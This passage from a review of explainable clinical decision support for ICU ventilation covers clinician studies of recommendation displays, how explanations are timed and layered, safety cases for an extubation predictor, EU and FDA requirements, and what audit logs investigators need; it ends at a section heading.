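An explanation of a change to smaller, faster breaths takes about 105 words if it covers driving pressure, carbon dioxide and the alternative rate. A clinician reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute needs about 25 seconds to read it, and longer to check anything it mentions. A consultant on a ward round can usually spare the time, but a nurse with an alarm sounding at the next bed may not be able to, and she may not need the sentence about dead space. Developers must therefore decide how much to show, when to show it and to whom. For ventilation, the most detailed evidence on these choices comes from the team designing the screens for IntelliLung.

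### How physicians and nurses reacted to the IntelliLung screens

Jung and colleagues designed the screens for a tablet that would stand beside each patient's ventilator monitor. Future users had narrowed the original 17 explanations to five, and they wanted only two of those next to the recommendation. One was output certainty, which the screen shows as a traffic light, a percentage and a category. The other was an "outlier warning", a yellow panel that names any input with a highly unusual value. A button opens a second level with the other three: the inputs available to the system, feature importance, and a simplified rule that approximates how the system reached its recommendation.

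The team then showed mock-ups of both levels to four resident physicians and, in a separate session, to four intensive-care nurses. Separating the groups reduced the risk that physicians would influence what the nurses said. Participants studied each screen in silence, discussed it and answered questions about what it showed. For the second-level explanations, they also picked a preferred version and rated it.

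| Explanation | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Output certainty | Accepted it and wanted a simple presentation | Accepted it as important |
| Outlier warning | Accepted it, but wanted the name "input warning" and a message when nothing is wrong | Accepted it, but wanted the exact value, a way to acknowledge the warning and a blank space when nothing is wrong |
| Available inputs | Chose the fullest version, with values and times | Chose the shortest version, with ticks and crosses, and still rated it poorly |
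| Feature importance | Chose a chart of the top seven inputs, but questioned how anyone would act on it | Chose the same chart, but doubted that nurses would use it |
| Simplified rule | Rejected it unanimously | Did not see it |

Physicians wanted the new name because "outlier" could suggest an abnormal value in a sick patient, whereas the warning is about whether the system's input is believable. The nurses also asked to be able to correct wrong values themselves. Both groups answered the questions about the displays correctly. Most of the nurses found feature importance easy to understand, but they objected that it did not fit their work.

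All four physicians judged the rule unsuitable for clinical work, although three found it appealing and easy to understand and the fourth did not answer that question. They feared that it would make the system look simpler than it is and that inexperienced staff would learn unvalidated rules. Two wrote that the rule could give "false security". A note saying the rule was only an approximation would have taken up more of the screen. Being easy to read is a hazard in a low-fidelity explanation, because readers have less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

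Operators of heart-lung machines, which take over circulation and breathing during heart surgery, had the opposite preference. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, showed four operators a decision tree, a table of probabilities and a counterfactual. The operators preferred the tree, and one said it left room to "construct my own decision making as well". But clinical experts had written both the recommendations and the tree, with no AI model involved, so the tree did not have to approximate a neural network, as a tree for IntelliLung would. A tree is a reasonable choice for a system that follows one, such as the fixed-rule platform that Su and colleagues are testing.

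The two IntelliLung groups also differed over old data. The physicians' preferred list of inputs gives the time of each measurement and marks old values with a yellow clock, but they insisted that physicians should decide whether a value is too old to use. The nurses preferred the list without times. One wrote that staff should be able to assume the system uses only the most recent blood gas, but even that may be many hours old.

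A study of eight people from one German hospital cannot settle how a ventilator display should look. Its mock-ups contained invented data and no patient cases, and participants made no clinical decisions with them. The study therefore recorded preferences, which later experiments show to be a poor guide to what influences clinicians. The comparison between professions is also weak. The physicians were still in training, but they belonged to a research group involved in IntelliLung and had helped with earlier design work. The nurses were new to the project and had at least nine years of intensive-care experience. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from experience or familiarity with the project rather than profession, as Jung and colleagues partly acknowledge.

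### What junior and senior staff need

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care. The interviews were about a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early-warning score. The tool does not advise on ventilation. Each participant saw alerts for two patients, with explanations from two methods that disagreed about the causes or their order of importance.

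Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff benefit more from detailed explanations because they are still learning to reason about patients. Senior staff, they say, look at an explanation mainly when the output differs from their own view or offers something new. This is plausible and fits the psychology of how experts select information, but the interviews give it limited support. Only two of the 14 participants mentioned experience as affecting the need for explanation, and only three had worked for less than ten years. The published quotation on this point comes from a senior nurse talking about her junior colleagues.

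Six participants pointed instead to the complexity of the patient or the decision. One nurse said that assigning a bed needs little explanation, unlike diagnosing a pneumonia that staff could mistake for chronic lung disease. On that view, a display should offer more detail for a difficult extubation than for a small change in oxygen, whoever is reading it.

Rahman and colleagues also argue that explanations become less important as staff get used to a tool. This is a prediction, since they interviewed people about a prototype and did not follow anyone over months of use. Participants were not very concerned when the two explanations disagreed, provided the alert was correct. But every alert in the exercise was correct, so the study cannot show whether an explanation would have helped anyone spot a false alert.

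Research outside medicine offers some support for giving novices more explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on decisions in educational tutoring, concludes that explanations can improve performance, particularly among novices, but that designers have to weigh this against over-reliance and the time available. Junior doctors have the most to learn from an explanation but may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

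### Showing how a risk has developed

Clinicians in both the Bristol and the Australian interviews asked for trends, which a chart of current feature importance does not show. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026) compares three ways of adding them. The underlying model estimates the risk that a patient will soon need a breathing tube, so it concerns the start of ventilation rather than the ventilator settings. It uses ten measurements over several hours and had an AUC of 0.94 in data from 4,608 patients.

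All three displays use SHAP scores. A force plot shows which inputs raise or lower the predicted risk, a bar chart shows each input's score as the length of a bar, and a heatmap uses colour to show how the scores change over time. The heatmap also shows the measurements, so a clinician can see a rising oxygen fraction and its growing effect on the prediction in one place. The researchers surveyed 206 clinicians through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants.

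The clinicians rated the heatmap the most useful, and about 55% preferred it, compared with 30% for the force plot and 15% for the bar chart. But they understood it least well, answering 76% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 92% for the force plot and 90% for the bar chart. The gap may partly reflect the mix of questions. Most were probably about heatmaps, since the average over all formats was 78%, close to the heatmap's score. Even so, choosing a display by preference alone would have selected one that the clinicians misinterpreted in about a quarter of their answers.

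The IntelliLung team had also tried a heatmap, and neither group wanted it for daily work. It showed how the importance of each input had changed from one recommendation to the next, but not the measurements themselves. Clinicians in the larger survey may have liked their heatmap because it included the measurements, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. A heatmap probably belongs on the second level, where a clinician on a round has time to study the trend. For an urgent change, a short sentence such as "oxygen need has risen for four hours" is safer.

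### Three checks on whether an explanation is timely

The age of the data should be counted from when the sample was taken, because counting from when the laboratory entered the result, or from when the recommendation appeared, makes old data look newer. IntelliLung updates its patient data every hour, so a recommendation can be almost an hour old when someone reads it, and the blood gas behind it much older. The display should show both the sample's age and any relevant change since it was taken, because a blood gas taken 20 minutes ago, just before a large change in respiratory rate, may be a worse guide than one taken three hours ago from a patient whose settings have stayed the same.

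The timing of an explanation has to suit the decision. Rahman and colleagues report that alerts can make clinicians more anxious if they come too early or too late, and that the right timing depends on the hospital, the patients and the available staff. If an explanation about a planned extubation appears just after the ward round, it may have to wait hours for the next round. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which examines decision support for medical emergencies, cites evidence that people respond differently to a recommendation depending on whether they see it before or after making their own initial decision. Asking clinicians to decide first takes time, so it suits only decisions that can wait.

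Reading time matters because the user must finish before the decision closes:

time to notice + time to read + time to check + time to act < time until the decision closes

Suppose a closed-loop controller gives 60 seconds' notice before it raises the oxygen. The nurse takes 20 seconds to reach the bed, 15 to read the message, 20 to check the sensor and 10 to stop the change. That adds up to 65 seconds, so the oxygen has already gone up. Shortening the message so that it takes five seconds to read would cut the total to 55. If checking the sensor took a minute, no rewording would help, and the controller would have to give more notice or wait for approval.

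*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers studies that timed decisions in seconds and one that asked users whether explanations arrived "in a timely and efficient manner". According to one of the studies, completion time does not measure performance. A nurse who accepts a proposal in four seconds may have understood it or may not have read it.

Jung, Schuler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Overview of basic design recommendations for user-centered explanation interfaces* that users may spend less time looking at explanations as the weeks go by. A test on the first day of use could therefore give a misleading picture of how users read explanations in the sixth month.

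### Always, on demand, or only when the clinician disagrees

An explanation that is always on screen reaches everyone, including people who would never think to ask for it, but it takes up space and staff may stop noticing it. Showing explanations on demand keeps the screen clear, and clinicians in several of these studies asked for this. Half of Rahman and colleagues' participants wanted explanations that were simple, concise or optional. The heart-lung machine operators did not want to have to respond to every suggestion, because they might not have time, but they wanted to be able to reopen the explanation after the operation.

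The weakness of explanations on demand is that people have to suspect a problem before they look. A nurse who is satisfied with a recommendation has little reason to open the second level, even if it contains the reason to reject that recommendation. Jung and colleagues expect that nurses will probably not use IntelliLung's second level, and advise against making any information nurses might need available only there.

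A third option is to show an explanation only when the clinician and the system disagree, which is when senior staff say they would look at one. To detect disagreement, the system needs a record of the clinician's view. It could ask for her judgement first, or treat the current settings as her view, although someone on the previous shift may have chosen them.

This option also misses the errors that the clinician and the system share. In the earlier example, the recommender makes 85 sound proposals and 15 unsound ones. Suppose the clinician's first judgement matches the system's in 80 cases, and both are wrong in 5 of those. In the other 20, the system is wrong 10 times and the clinician 10 times. Explanations that appear only on disagreement would cover 10 of the 15 unsound proposals and leave out the 5 that the clinician agreed with. Shared errors are likely in ventilation because the clinician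 and the system often rely on the same blood gas result.

Software could also adapt its explanations to the user's level of trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) presents the hypothesis that supporting explanations work better when shown only at moments of low trust than when shown every time. The aim is to stop people from rejecting sound advice. At the bedside, however, low trust is sometimes warranted. A system that responds to a nurse's doubts only with arguments for its proposal could lead her to abandon a justified override, so it must also show evidence against the proposal.

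These options can work together if each covers different information. Warnings about the inputs and a short reason for the proposal should always be visible. The full list of inputs and feature importance can be shown on request. If the clinician disagrees, the system can show a comparison between the proposed settings and the clinician's choice. There is little evidence for any such arrangement. In a 2025 review, Jung and colleagues condensed 240 recommendations from 47 articles into 64, more than half of which rested on only one or two articles. They found no proof that following the recommendations makes explanations more effective.

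### Adapting to profession, experience or choice

Many designers want the display to fit the person reading it, but each way of doing so can remove something that person needs.

| The display adapts to | What it could hide | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | The age of a blood gas, from a nurse about to change a setting | Show the age of decisive inputs to everyone |
| Experience | A known weakness of the system, from a consultant who is new to it | Treat experience with the software separately from clinical experience |
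| The user's own choice | A warning that someone on the previous shift switched off | Lock safety warnings and reset other choices at handover |

Profession is the easiest user characteristic to specify, because hospitals already record it and use it to decide who may change a ventilator setting. But a user's profession is only a rough guide to what explanation they need. A nurse with 15 years in intensive care may know more about ventilators than a doctor in her first month there.

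Experience is harder to define because it has several parts. A consultant may know ventilation thoroughly and still be new to the software or the patient. A doctor whom Clark and colleagues interviewed said that, after time away from the ward, it is hard to work out a long-stay patient's current problem. That doctor would need a summary of the patient's course whatever her seniority, and software could not infer this need from her job title.

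Letting users choose their own settings means designers don't have to guess what they need. Rahman and colleagues recommend adjustable detail, and the heart-lung machine operators wanted to set their own alert thresholds. But people choose their settings on ordinary days, before they know what they will need in an emergency. For example, a nurse who turns off a warning because it is usually trivial will also miss it when the problem is serious.

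Adapting explanations automatically to each user is also difficult on the IntelliLung tablet because the device is assigned to a bed. It would have to identify the user, and logging in takes time. Two people may also need to discuss the same screen, which is awkward if the explanation is tailored to one of them. Showing everyone the same first level, with optional detail, avoids both problems, provided that level includes everything that could make the proposal unsafe.

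### One recommendation, seen by a nurse and a consultant

A hypothetical patient has a tidal volume of 420 mL and a respiratory rate of 24. Five hours ago, when the rate was 28, a blood gas showed an arterial carbon dioxide of 34 mmHg, which is slightly low. An hour later, staff lowered the rate to 24 but did not repeat the blood gas. The recommender still treats 34 as the current value and proposes a rate of 20.

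The system predicts that, with everything else unchanged, lowering the rate from 24 to 20 will raise carbon dioxide from 34 to 34 × 24 ÷ 20, or about 41 mmHg, which looks ideal. But staff have already lowered the rate from 28 to 24 since the 34 was measured, and this has probably corrected the problem by raising the level to 34 × 28 ÷ 24, or about 40. Lowering the rate again would take it to about 48.

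A poor display would show a green light, "85% certain" and a bar chart with low carbon dioxide at the top. All of that could be faithful to the model's calculation, and a busy nurse might accept the proposal in seconds. A better first level would read:

> The blood gas is 5 hours old, and staff have lowered the rate from 28 to 24 breaths a minute since that sample. Exhaled carbon dioxide has risen from 29 to 35 mmHg since then. The proposal is to lower the rate further, to 20 breaths a minute. No certainty is shown because the blood gas predates the current rate. The suggested check is a new blood gas before changing the rate.

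At night, the nurse can read this display in about 16 seconds. The warning comes before the proposal and gives the age of the sample, so she does not have to subtract clock times across midnight. The rise in exhaled carbon dioxide is a second, more recent sign that the old value no longer applies. The display omits the certainty figure because a percentage based on an outdated input would make the proposal seem better supported than it is. The nurse can leave the rate alone, take a blood gas and call the doctor if the result is abnormal.

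If the same recommendation came up on a ward round, the consultant would see the same first level. She has more time and a wider decision to make, since she sets the carbon dioxide target and the plan for the day. So the second level could give her more information.

| Detail on the second level | What the consultant learns |
|---|---|
| Each input with its value and age | The rate and exhaled carbon dioxide are current, but the arterial value is not |
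| Feature importance | The outdated value had the most influence on the proposal |
| Two forecasts: 34 to 41 mmHg if the blood gas still applies, 40 to 48 if it does not | The proposal makes sense only if the earlier change of rate had no effect |
| Twelve-hour trends in rate, tidal volume and exhaled carbon dioxide | Whether the patient was otherwise stable when the level rose |

Feature importance is more useful here than it was to the IntelliLung physicians who wondered how to act on it. Together with the age of each input, it shows whether an old value matters. Outdated measurements that largely determine the proposal belong in the warning, and those with almost no influence on it could stay on the second level. The score only helps if it has high fidelity, which developers can check by rerunning the model with plausible current values in place of the outdated ones.

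The nurse could easily miss the problem under the other arrangements. If she had heard at handover that carbon dioxide was low, she would probably agree with the proposal, so a display that gives explanations only when the user disagrees would show her none. A nurses' version without measurement times would not show how old the sample was. When she acknowledges the warning, the system should record who did so and when, but keep the warning visible for the doctor and the next shift. Once the new blood gas result arrives, the system should withdraw the old proposal so that nobody accepts it by mistake, and calculate again.

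## Giving regulators and researchers the evidence they need

The explanations described so far help a clinician judge one output for one patient. A regulator has to judge how a system will perform for thousands of future patients, and a researcher wants to know whether the patterns it learned will hold in another hospital. The same methods can help regulators and researchers if developers apply them to the model as a whole, for example by averaging feature importance over every patient in a dataset. The results can go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

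In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Jia, McDermid and colleagues built part of such a case for the York extubation model. They divided development into four phases and looked for explanation methods that could supply evidence in each. Their safety requirement was a timely prediction of readiness for extubation.

### What each method revealed about the York model

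Development starts with data management. Jia and colleagues want training data to have the right formats and units, few gaps, correct values, clinical relevance and a reasonable balance of patients and outcomes. Most explanation methods cannot help here because there is no model to explain yet. One exception is prototypes, which are typical patients that software picks out to summarise a large dataset. A reviewer could read 20 of them and notice, for instance, that nearly all had come from surgery. The researchers produced no prototypes for the York model and left this part of the argument incomplete. A regulator would want it completed, because the team had dropped more than half of the admissions over missing or plainly wrong values, and a live system would have to handle similar patients.

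Next, developers choose a type of algorithm and record why. The York team chose a neural network because its AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. Jia and colleagues say that developers should prefer a readable model if it performs about as well, so this branch of the argument depends on a fair comparison. The published margins of error, ±0.010 for the network and ±0.000 for logistic regression, are not enough to establish that the comparison was fair. No test on a realistic number of patients could measure an AUC as exactly as ±0.000, so the margins probably show how much the results varied when the team retrained each model, not how much they would vary with different patients.

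During model learning, the team had to decide whether to include patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that they needed the tube back within 48 hours. It trained the network both ways and picked at random one test case on which the two versions disagreed. The version trained without failures correctly predicted that the patient would stay intubated, while the version trained with them predicted readiness. The researchers then looked for influential instances, the training records that most affected this prediction. Deleting each record in turn and retraining would take far too long, so they used an influence function to estimate the effect:

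influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training record, t is the test case and L is the model's error. Each ∇L measures how the error on z or t changes with small changes in the model's parameters, and H measures the curvature of the total training error at the parameters' final values. A positive result means that giving z more weight in training would increase the error on t.

Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients with failed extubations. Among the most influential records from such patients, more were harmful than helpful, so Jia and colleagues left the failures out. This is weak evidence for a decision that shaped the whole model. If the 249 failures were included, they would make up about a tenth of all admissions. If they also supplied a tenth of the training records, 15 records drawn at random would include three or more from failures about one time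 in six. Comparing the model's errors with and without the failures, over all test patients, would give stronger evidence, but the team reports only that accuracy changed slightly. Influence functions are better suited to finding suspect records, such as those with a wrong label, for a person to check.

The last phase is verification and validation. Verification checks that software meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. Developers need ordinary software testing to show that the code is correct and that the same inputs always give the same output, because explanations cannot show either. Jia and colleagues use explanations to support the claims that the model relies on clinically sensible factors and that it does not depend too heavily on any one input.

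The evidence that the model relies on sensible factors is a ranking of its inputs by average feature importance. Several of the top five, including sedation score and oxygen fraction, match a published weaning checklist. The ranking helps to rule out a grossly implausible model, but it would be more convincing if clinicians had written down the ranking they expected before seeing the result, because people can often justify a list after reading it. An average near zero, such as the model's score for age, can also hide effects that raise the prediction for some patients and lower it for others.

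The team used counterfactuals to examine the claim about dependence on single inputs. The further a patient's values have to move before the prediction flips, the harder the model is to fool, so the average distance over many patients can serve as a robustness score. The researchers generated three counterfactuals for the 78-year-old woman for whom the model's output was 0.93. One, discussed earlier, changed nine inputs, and the other two changed only five each.

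| Input | Recorded | Counterfactual A | Counterfactual B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing trial | No result | Passed | Passed |
| PEEP | 10 cmH₂O | 5 cmH₂O | 5 cmH₂O |
| Ventilator mode | Mainly controlled breaths | Different pressure-controlled mode | Mode that supports her own breaths |
| Respiratory rate | 24 | 26 | 24 |
| Arterial oxygen | 124 mmHg | 108 mmHg | 124 mmHg |
| Oxygen saturation | 98% | 98% | 96% |
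| Tidal volume | 541 mL | 541 mL | 560 mL |
| Oxygen fraction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Breaths of her own | 0 per minute | 0 per minute | 0 per minute |
| Output (below 0.5 means "ready") | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Jia and colleagues take the need for at least five changes as a sign that the prediction is robust for this patient, but add that one patient cannot establish robustness for the model. Both counterfactuals are also concerning, because the model predicts readiness for a woman who is on 100% oxygen and takes no breaths of her own, and clinicians would not normally consider extubating such a patient. In counterfactual B, the changes in saturation and tidal volume are trivial, so most of the fall from 0.93 to 0.36 probably came from PEEP, the ventilator mode and the breathing trial, all of which staff set or record. One wrong entry for the breathing trial and two routine changes of settings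 might therefore be enough to produce a prediction of "ready". Testers could check this by changing only those three inputs.

### How the findings enter a safety case

Jia and colleagues drew their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram for safety cases. Their main claim, that the model meets the requirement for timely predictions, is at the top, with supporting claims underneath. Each branch ends in evidence or in a diamond that marks unfinished work. The evidence includes influential instances, feature importance and counterfactuals, as well as the AUC results. The diamonds, which are just as useful to a regulator, mark data quality, software correctness, the remaining training choices and robustness beyond one patient.

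Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but not sufficient for it. One reason is that researchers have no agreed way of telling which explanation method is best, and published comparisons rank the same methods differently. Another is that an explanation describes what a model does, but a clinician still has to judge whether it should do that. Jia and colleagues expect developers to add software analysis, measures of how much of the model the tests exercised, and often clinical trials. The York model had not been in clinical use.

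They also represent safety as a hexagon, with axes for performance, data management, the human–machine interface, robustness, explainability and other safety controls. They offer the area enclosed by a system's scores as a rough guide, and regulators should treat it only as that. A system with full marks on five axes and zero for its interface would still fill two-thirds of the hexagon, although clinicians could not use it safely.

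### One line of a safety case

The two odd counterfactuals point to a hazard that a safety case for an extubation predictor should cover. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The predictor reports "ready" on misleading data, and the patient goes into respiratory failure after extubation |
| Possible cause | Someone records a passed breathing trial in the wrong patient's chart |
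| Requirement | If a decisive input is too old or conflicts with another, the predictor withholds "ready" and names the suspect input |
| Test | Testers plant such errors in 300 records from a hospital that supplied no training data, and the predictor must withhold "ready" every time |
| Remaining doubt | Some wrong values look plausible, and testers may not have thought of every kind of error |

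Explanations help define both the requirement and the test. Feature importance helps developers decide which inputs are decisive. Counterfactual searches across many patients show which combinations of entries flip the prediction, so testers know which errors to introduce.

A perfect score on 300 independent cases would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the predictor misses less than about 1% of errors. If it missed 1%, its chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a group of hospitals made 20,000 predictions a year and 2% of them used misleading data, a 1% miss rate would still let through four errors a year. Testers also need to run unaltered records, because a predictor that always withheld its advice would otherwise pass.

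The 1% figure applies only to errors like the planted ones. No consistency check will catch a blood gas from another patient if it looks normal, because it conflicts with nothing. The developer should state this uncertainty in the safety case and list the remaining safeguards, such as the physician's own examination and close monitoring after extubation. A software test cannot show whether physicians will still examine the patient as carefully once a screen displays "ready".

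### What EU law requires

The two EU laws that matter most for ventilation software are the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which already applies, and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which will add duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the device rules, the highest risk class includes software that guides treatment if a decision based on it could cause death, and closed-loop systems whose diagnostic function largely determines treatment. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess such products before sale. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

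Some of the resulting duties are to inform users about the system, and others concern individual outputs.

| Provision | Information about the system | Individual outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions must cover purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures | Users must be able to interpret outputs, and instructions must describe any explanation features |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits and stay aware of over-reliance | They must be able to interpret an output correctly and disregard, override or reverse it |
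| AI Act, Article 86 | No duty | A person whom a decision significantly affects can ask for the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Medical Device Regulation | Instructions must cover intended use, performance, warnings and remaining risks | No specific duty to explain |

A developer could meet much of Article 13 with a good manual. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 prescribes feature importance, counterfactuals or any other explanation method. Still, a system that displayed only "ready" and gave the physician no means of interpreting it would be hard to reconcile with either article.

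Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to an explanation, but it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. A ventilator system is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so a patient's family could not normally use Article 86 to demand an explanation of an extubation decision.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices, including those in Articles 13 and 14, by a year to 2 August 2028. Any type and model of system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Years after 2028, other hospitals could still be buying software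 that has never had to meet either article.

The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A of the Act's Annex I, where the Act's requirements apply directly, but moved machinery to Section B, where most of them apply only through the sector's own law. It also added Article 2(13), which allows specific duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, to be limited where device law gives equal or better protection. The European Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. It could plausibly treat the two sets of rules on instructions as equivalent. That would be harder for the interpretation of individual outputs, because the device rules include no specific duty on this.

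Medical devices may also move to Section B. The Commission proposed this in December 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. In *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written before the Omnibus became law, Taylor Wessing expected the question to be settled mainly in the revision of the device rules. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, suggests the move would matter less to developers, arguing in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that it would simply have transferred the same requirements into device law.

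### What the FDA asks for

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the most relevant condition here, which is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, without relying primarily on them. Explaining recommendations is therefore a condition of the exemption, not a requirement for every product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January.

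DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog summary of the guidance, lists what the software must disclose in plain language: the inputs, the data behind the logic, how developers built and validated the model, and any known limitations, missing data or uncertainty. A manual can describe the validation, but missing data vary by patient, so the screen has to report when a patient's blood gas is missing.

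Few ventilation systems are likely to qualify for the exemption. Under the 2026 guidance, time pressure weakens the claim that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. This is reasonable, since a nurse with 20 seconds cannot review that basis however well the screen presents it. The National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not specified which decisions are "time-critical". Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says that developers of software that interprets signals should also expect device oversight. This would probably apply to tools that analyse a ventilator's pressure and flow curves.

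An extubation predictor for ward rounds has a better claim to not being a device, because the physician has time to check it. But Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an FDA example in which software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours is still a device. Chen and colleagues' prediction of extubation success over 48 hours looks similar.

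If a product does not qualify for the exemption, the FDA regulates it as a device and can ask for evidence of safety and effectiveness. No general US rule requires the device to explain each output, so an opaque recommender can reach the market if its manufacturer supplies that evidence. An exempt tool has to show the basis for its advice but needs no FDA review, so a hospital should not take the exemption as a sign that the advice is accurate.

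In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. These voluntary principles recommend telling users a device's purpose, performance, limitations and, where available, the logic behind its outputs, in a form and at a time that suit the user. They treat explainability as one part of transparency, a view Jia and colleagues had already adopted from an FDA workshop in 2021.

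The FDA's separate guidance for closed-loop controllers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers ventilators that adjust oxygen or PEEP in response to oxygen saturation or exhaled carbon dioxide. It lists flawed algorithms, a lack of operational transparency and automation bias (the tendency to believe automated information without verifying it) among the hazards of automation. A manufacturer should therefore treat an unclear display as a risk to control and test, much like a faulty sensor. The guidance is not binding. It makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, but advises manufacturers of controllers that use it to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

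### What an investigator needs from the log

The medical record alone rarely shows how a system produced a harmful recommendation. It may contain a corrected blood gas result that the system never received, and rerunning the software after an update may give a different answer. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both providers and hospitals will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The article does not specify what each log entry must contain for medical devices. An investigator would need at least the following.

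| Log entry | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Every input as received, with its unit, source, sampling time and arrival time | Whether a value was wrong, late or from another patient |
| Values that the system filled in or rejected | Whether the advice used a measurement or an assumption |
| Versions of the software, model, thresholds, reward and explanation method | Whether an update changed the advice |
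| The full output, with its certainty, the alternatives and the results of safety checks | What the system proposed and what it ruled out |
| The screen as displayed, including warnings and any details the user opened | What the user could have known |
| The user's role, response and reason, with the time of each action | Whether someone accepted, changed or overrode the advice |
| Actual ventilator settings, alarms and later measurements | Whether the change happened and what followed |
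| For a controller, signal quality, limits in force and each switch between automatic and manual control | What was controlling the ventilator at each moment |

The system has to store each explanation, because some methods use random sampling and may produce different scores when rerun. It should also log the times when it gave no output, since staff may have waited for advice that never came. All devices need synchronised clocks. If the ventilator's clock runs four minutes behind the recommender's, a change that followed the advice could appear to have come before it.

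Suppose a nurse accepted the proposal discussed earlier to lower the rate to 20 breaths a minute based on a five-hour-old blood gas, and the patient's carbon dioxide rose to 48 mmHg. The log might show that a newer result had reached the laboratory system 40 minutes before the proposal but never reached the recommender, which would suggest a fault in the connection between them. If no newer result existed and the screen showed a green light with no warning, the display was at fault. If the nurse had acknowledged a clear warning, the investigator would ask about her workload and training before blaming her.

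Six months is a short time to keep the log, because a complaint or lawsuit can arrive years later. Investigators also need it quickly, since EU device rules generally give manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if the patient has died. Hospitals should decide in advance who may read the entries about staff. If nurses expect managers to use the log against them, they may give the same safe reason for every override, which would make the recorded reasons useless.

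### Looking for shortcuts and drift

Researchers can use logs and data from many patients to look for faults that they could not detect from a single incident. One such fault is relying on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data without reflecting the patient's condition. The York model's use of the ventilator mode and the breathing trial may be an example, since both partly reflect the clinicians' judgement.

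Feature importance scores can suggest that a model relies on a shortcut but cannot confirm it, partly because importance is split among correlated inputs. Researchers could test for a shortcut by training a second model only on staff decisions, such as the ventilator mode, the sedation and whether anyone ordered a breathing trial. If its AUC came close to the full model's, much of the full model's apparent skill might come from recognising clinicians' plans. Researchers could also test the full model in a hospital with a different weaning routine.

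Missing data can also act as a shortcut. Staff take more blood samples from patients who worry them, so a model may learn from the number of samples as well as from the results. To detect this, researchers need to know which values were missing and when staff took each measurement. A cleaned table with every gap filled shows neither. Researchers also need data labelled by hospital and a copy of the model whose inputs they can change one at a time.

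Influential instances, the training records most responsible for a prediction, can help explain a model's errors in a particular group of patients. Jia and colleagues suggest tracing wrong predictions back to these records. If the records come from a few unusual patients, the training data may include too few patients from that group for the model to be reliable for them.

The other fault is drift, a loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or practice change. Suppose that last year 160 of 200 patients with a predicted success rate of 80% came off the ventilator successfully, and this year only 140 of 200 did. If the true rate were still 80%, the number would typically vary by about six either way, so a shortfall of 20 is unlikely to be chance. Monthly feature importance could then help researchers find the cause. If the importance score for oxygen saturation jumped in the month when the unit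 bought new sensors, they would check the sensors first. A change in the mix of patients can also alter the scores, so the jump alone would not prove that the sensors were the cause.

The system's influence on care complicates this work. If staff delay extubation in patients with low scores, nobody learns how those patients would have done without the delay. If staff instead extubate them and give extra support, some correct warnings will look like false alarms. Researchers can use logs of who saw each score to identify the patients whose care it could have affected. Running an update before showing clinicians its output gives a cleaner comparison. Developers also have to regenerate the explanations after every update, as Jia and colleagues advise, because the old ones describe the previous model.

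## What experiments show about explanations, trust and overriding

A log can show that a nurse refused a proposal, but not whether she would have accepted it without the on-screen explanation. To find that out, researchers need an experiment that varies both whether the advice is sound and whether it comes with an explanation. If explanations support appropriate reliance, clinicians who see them should accept more of the sound advice or reject more of the unsound advice, without doing worse on the other. Few experiments vary both, and none of those described below concerns ventilator settings. The most relevant ones concern drug doses in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the diagnosis of acute respiratory failure.

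### Advice changed the doses, but explanations added nothing measurable

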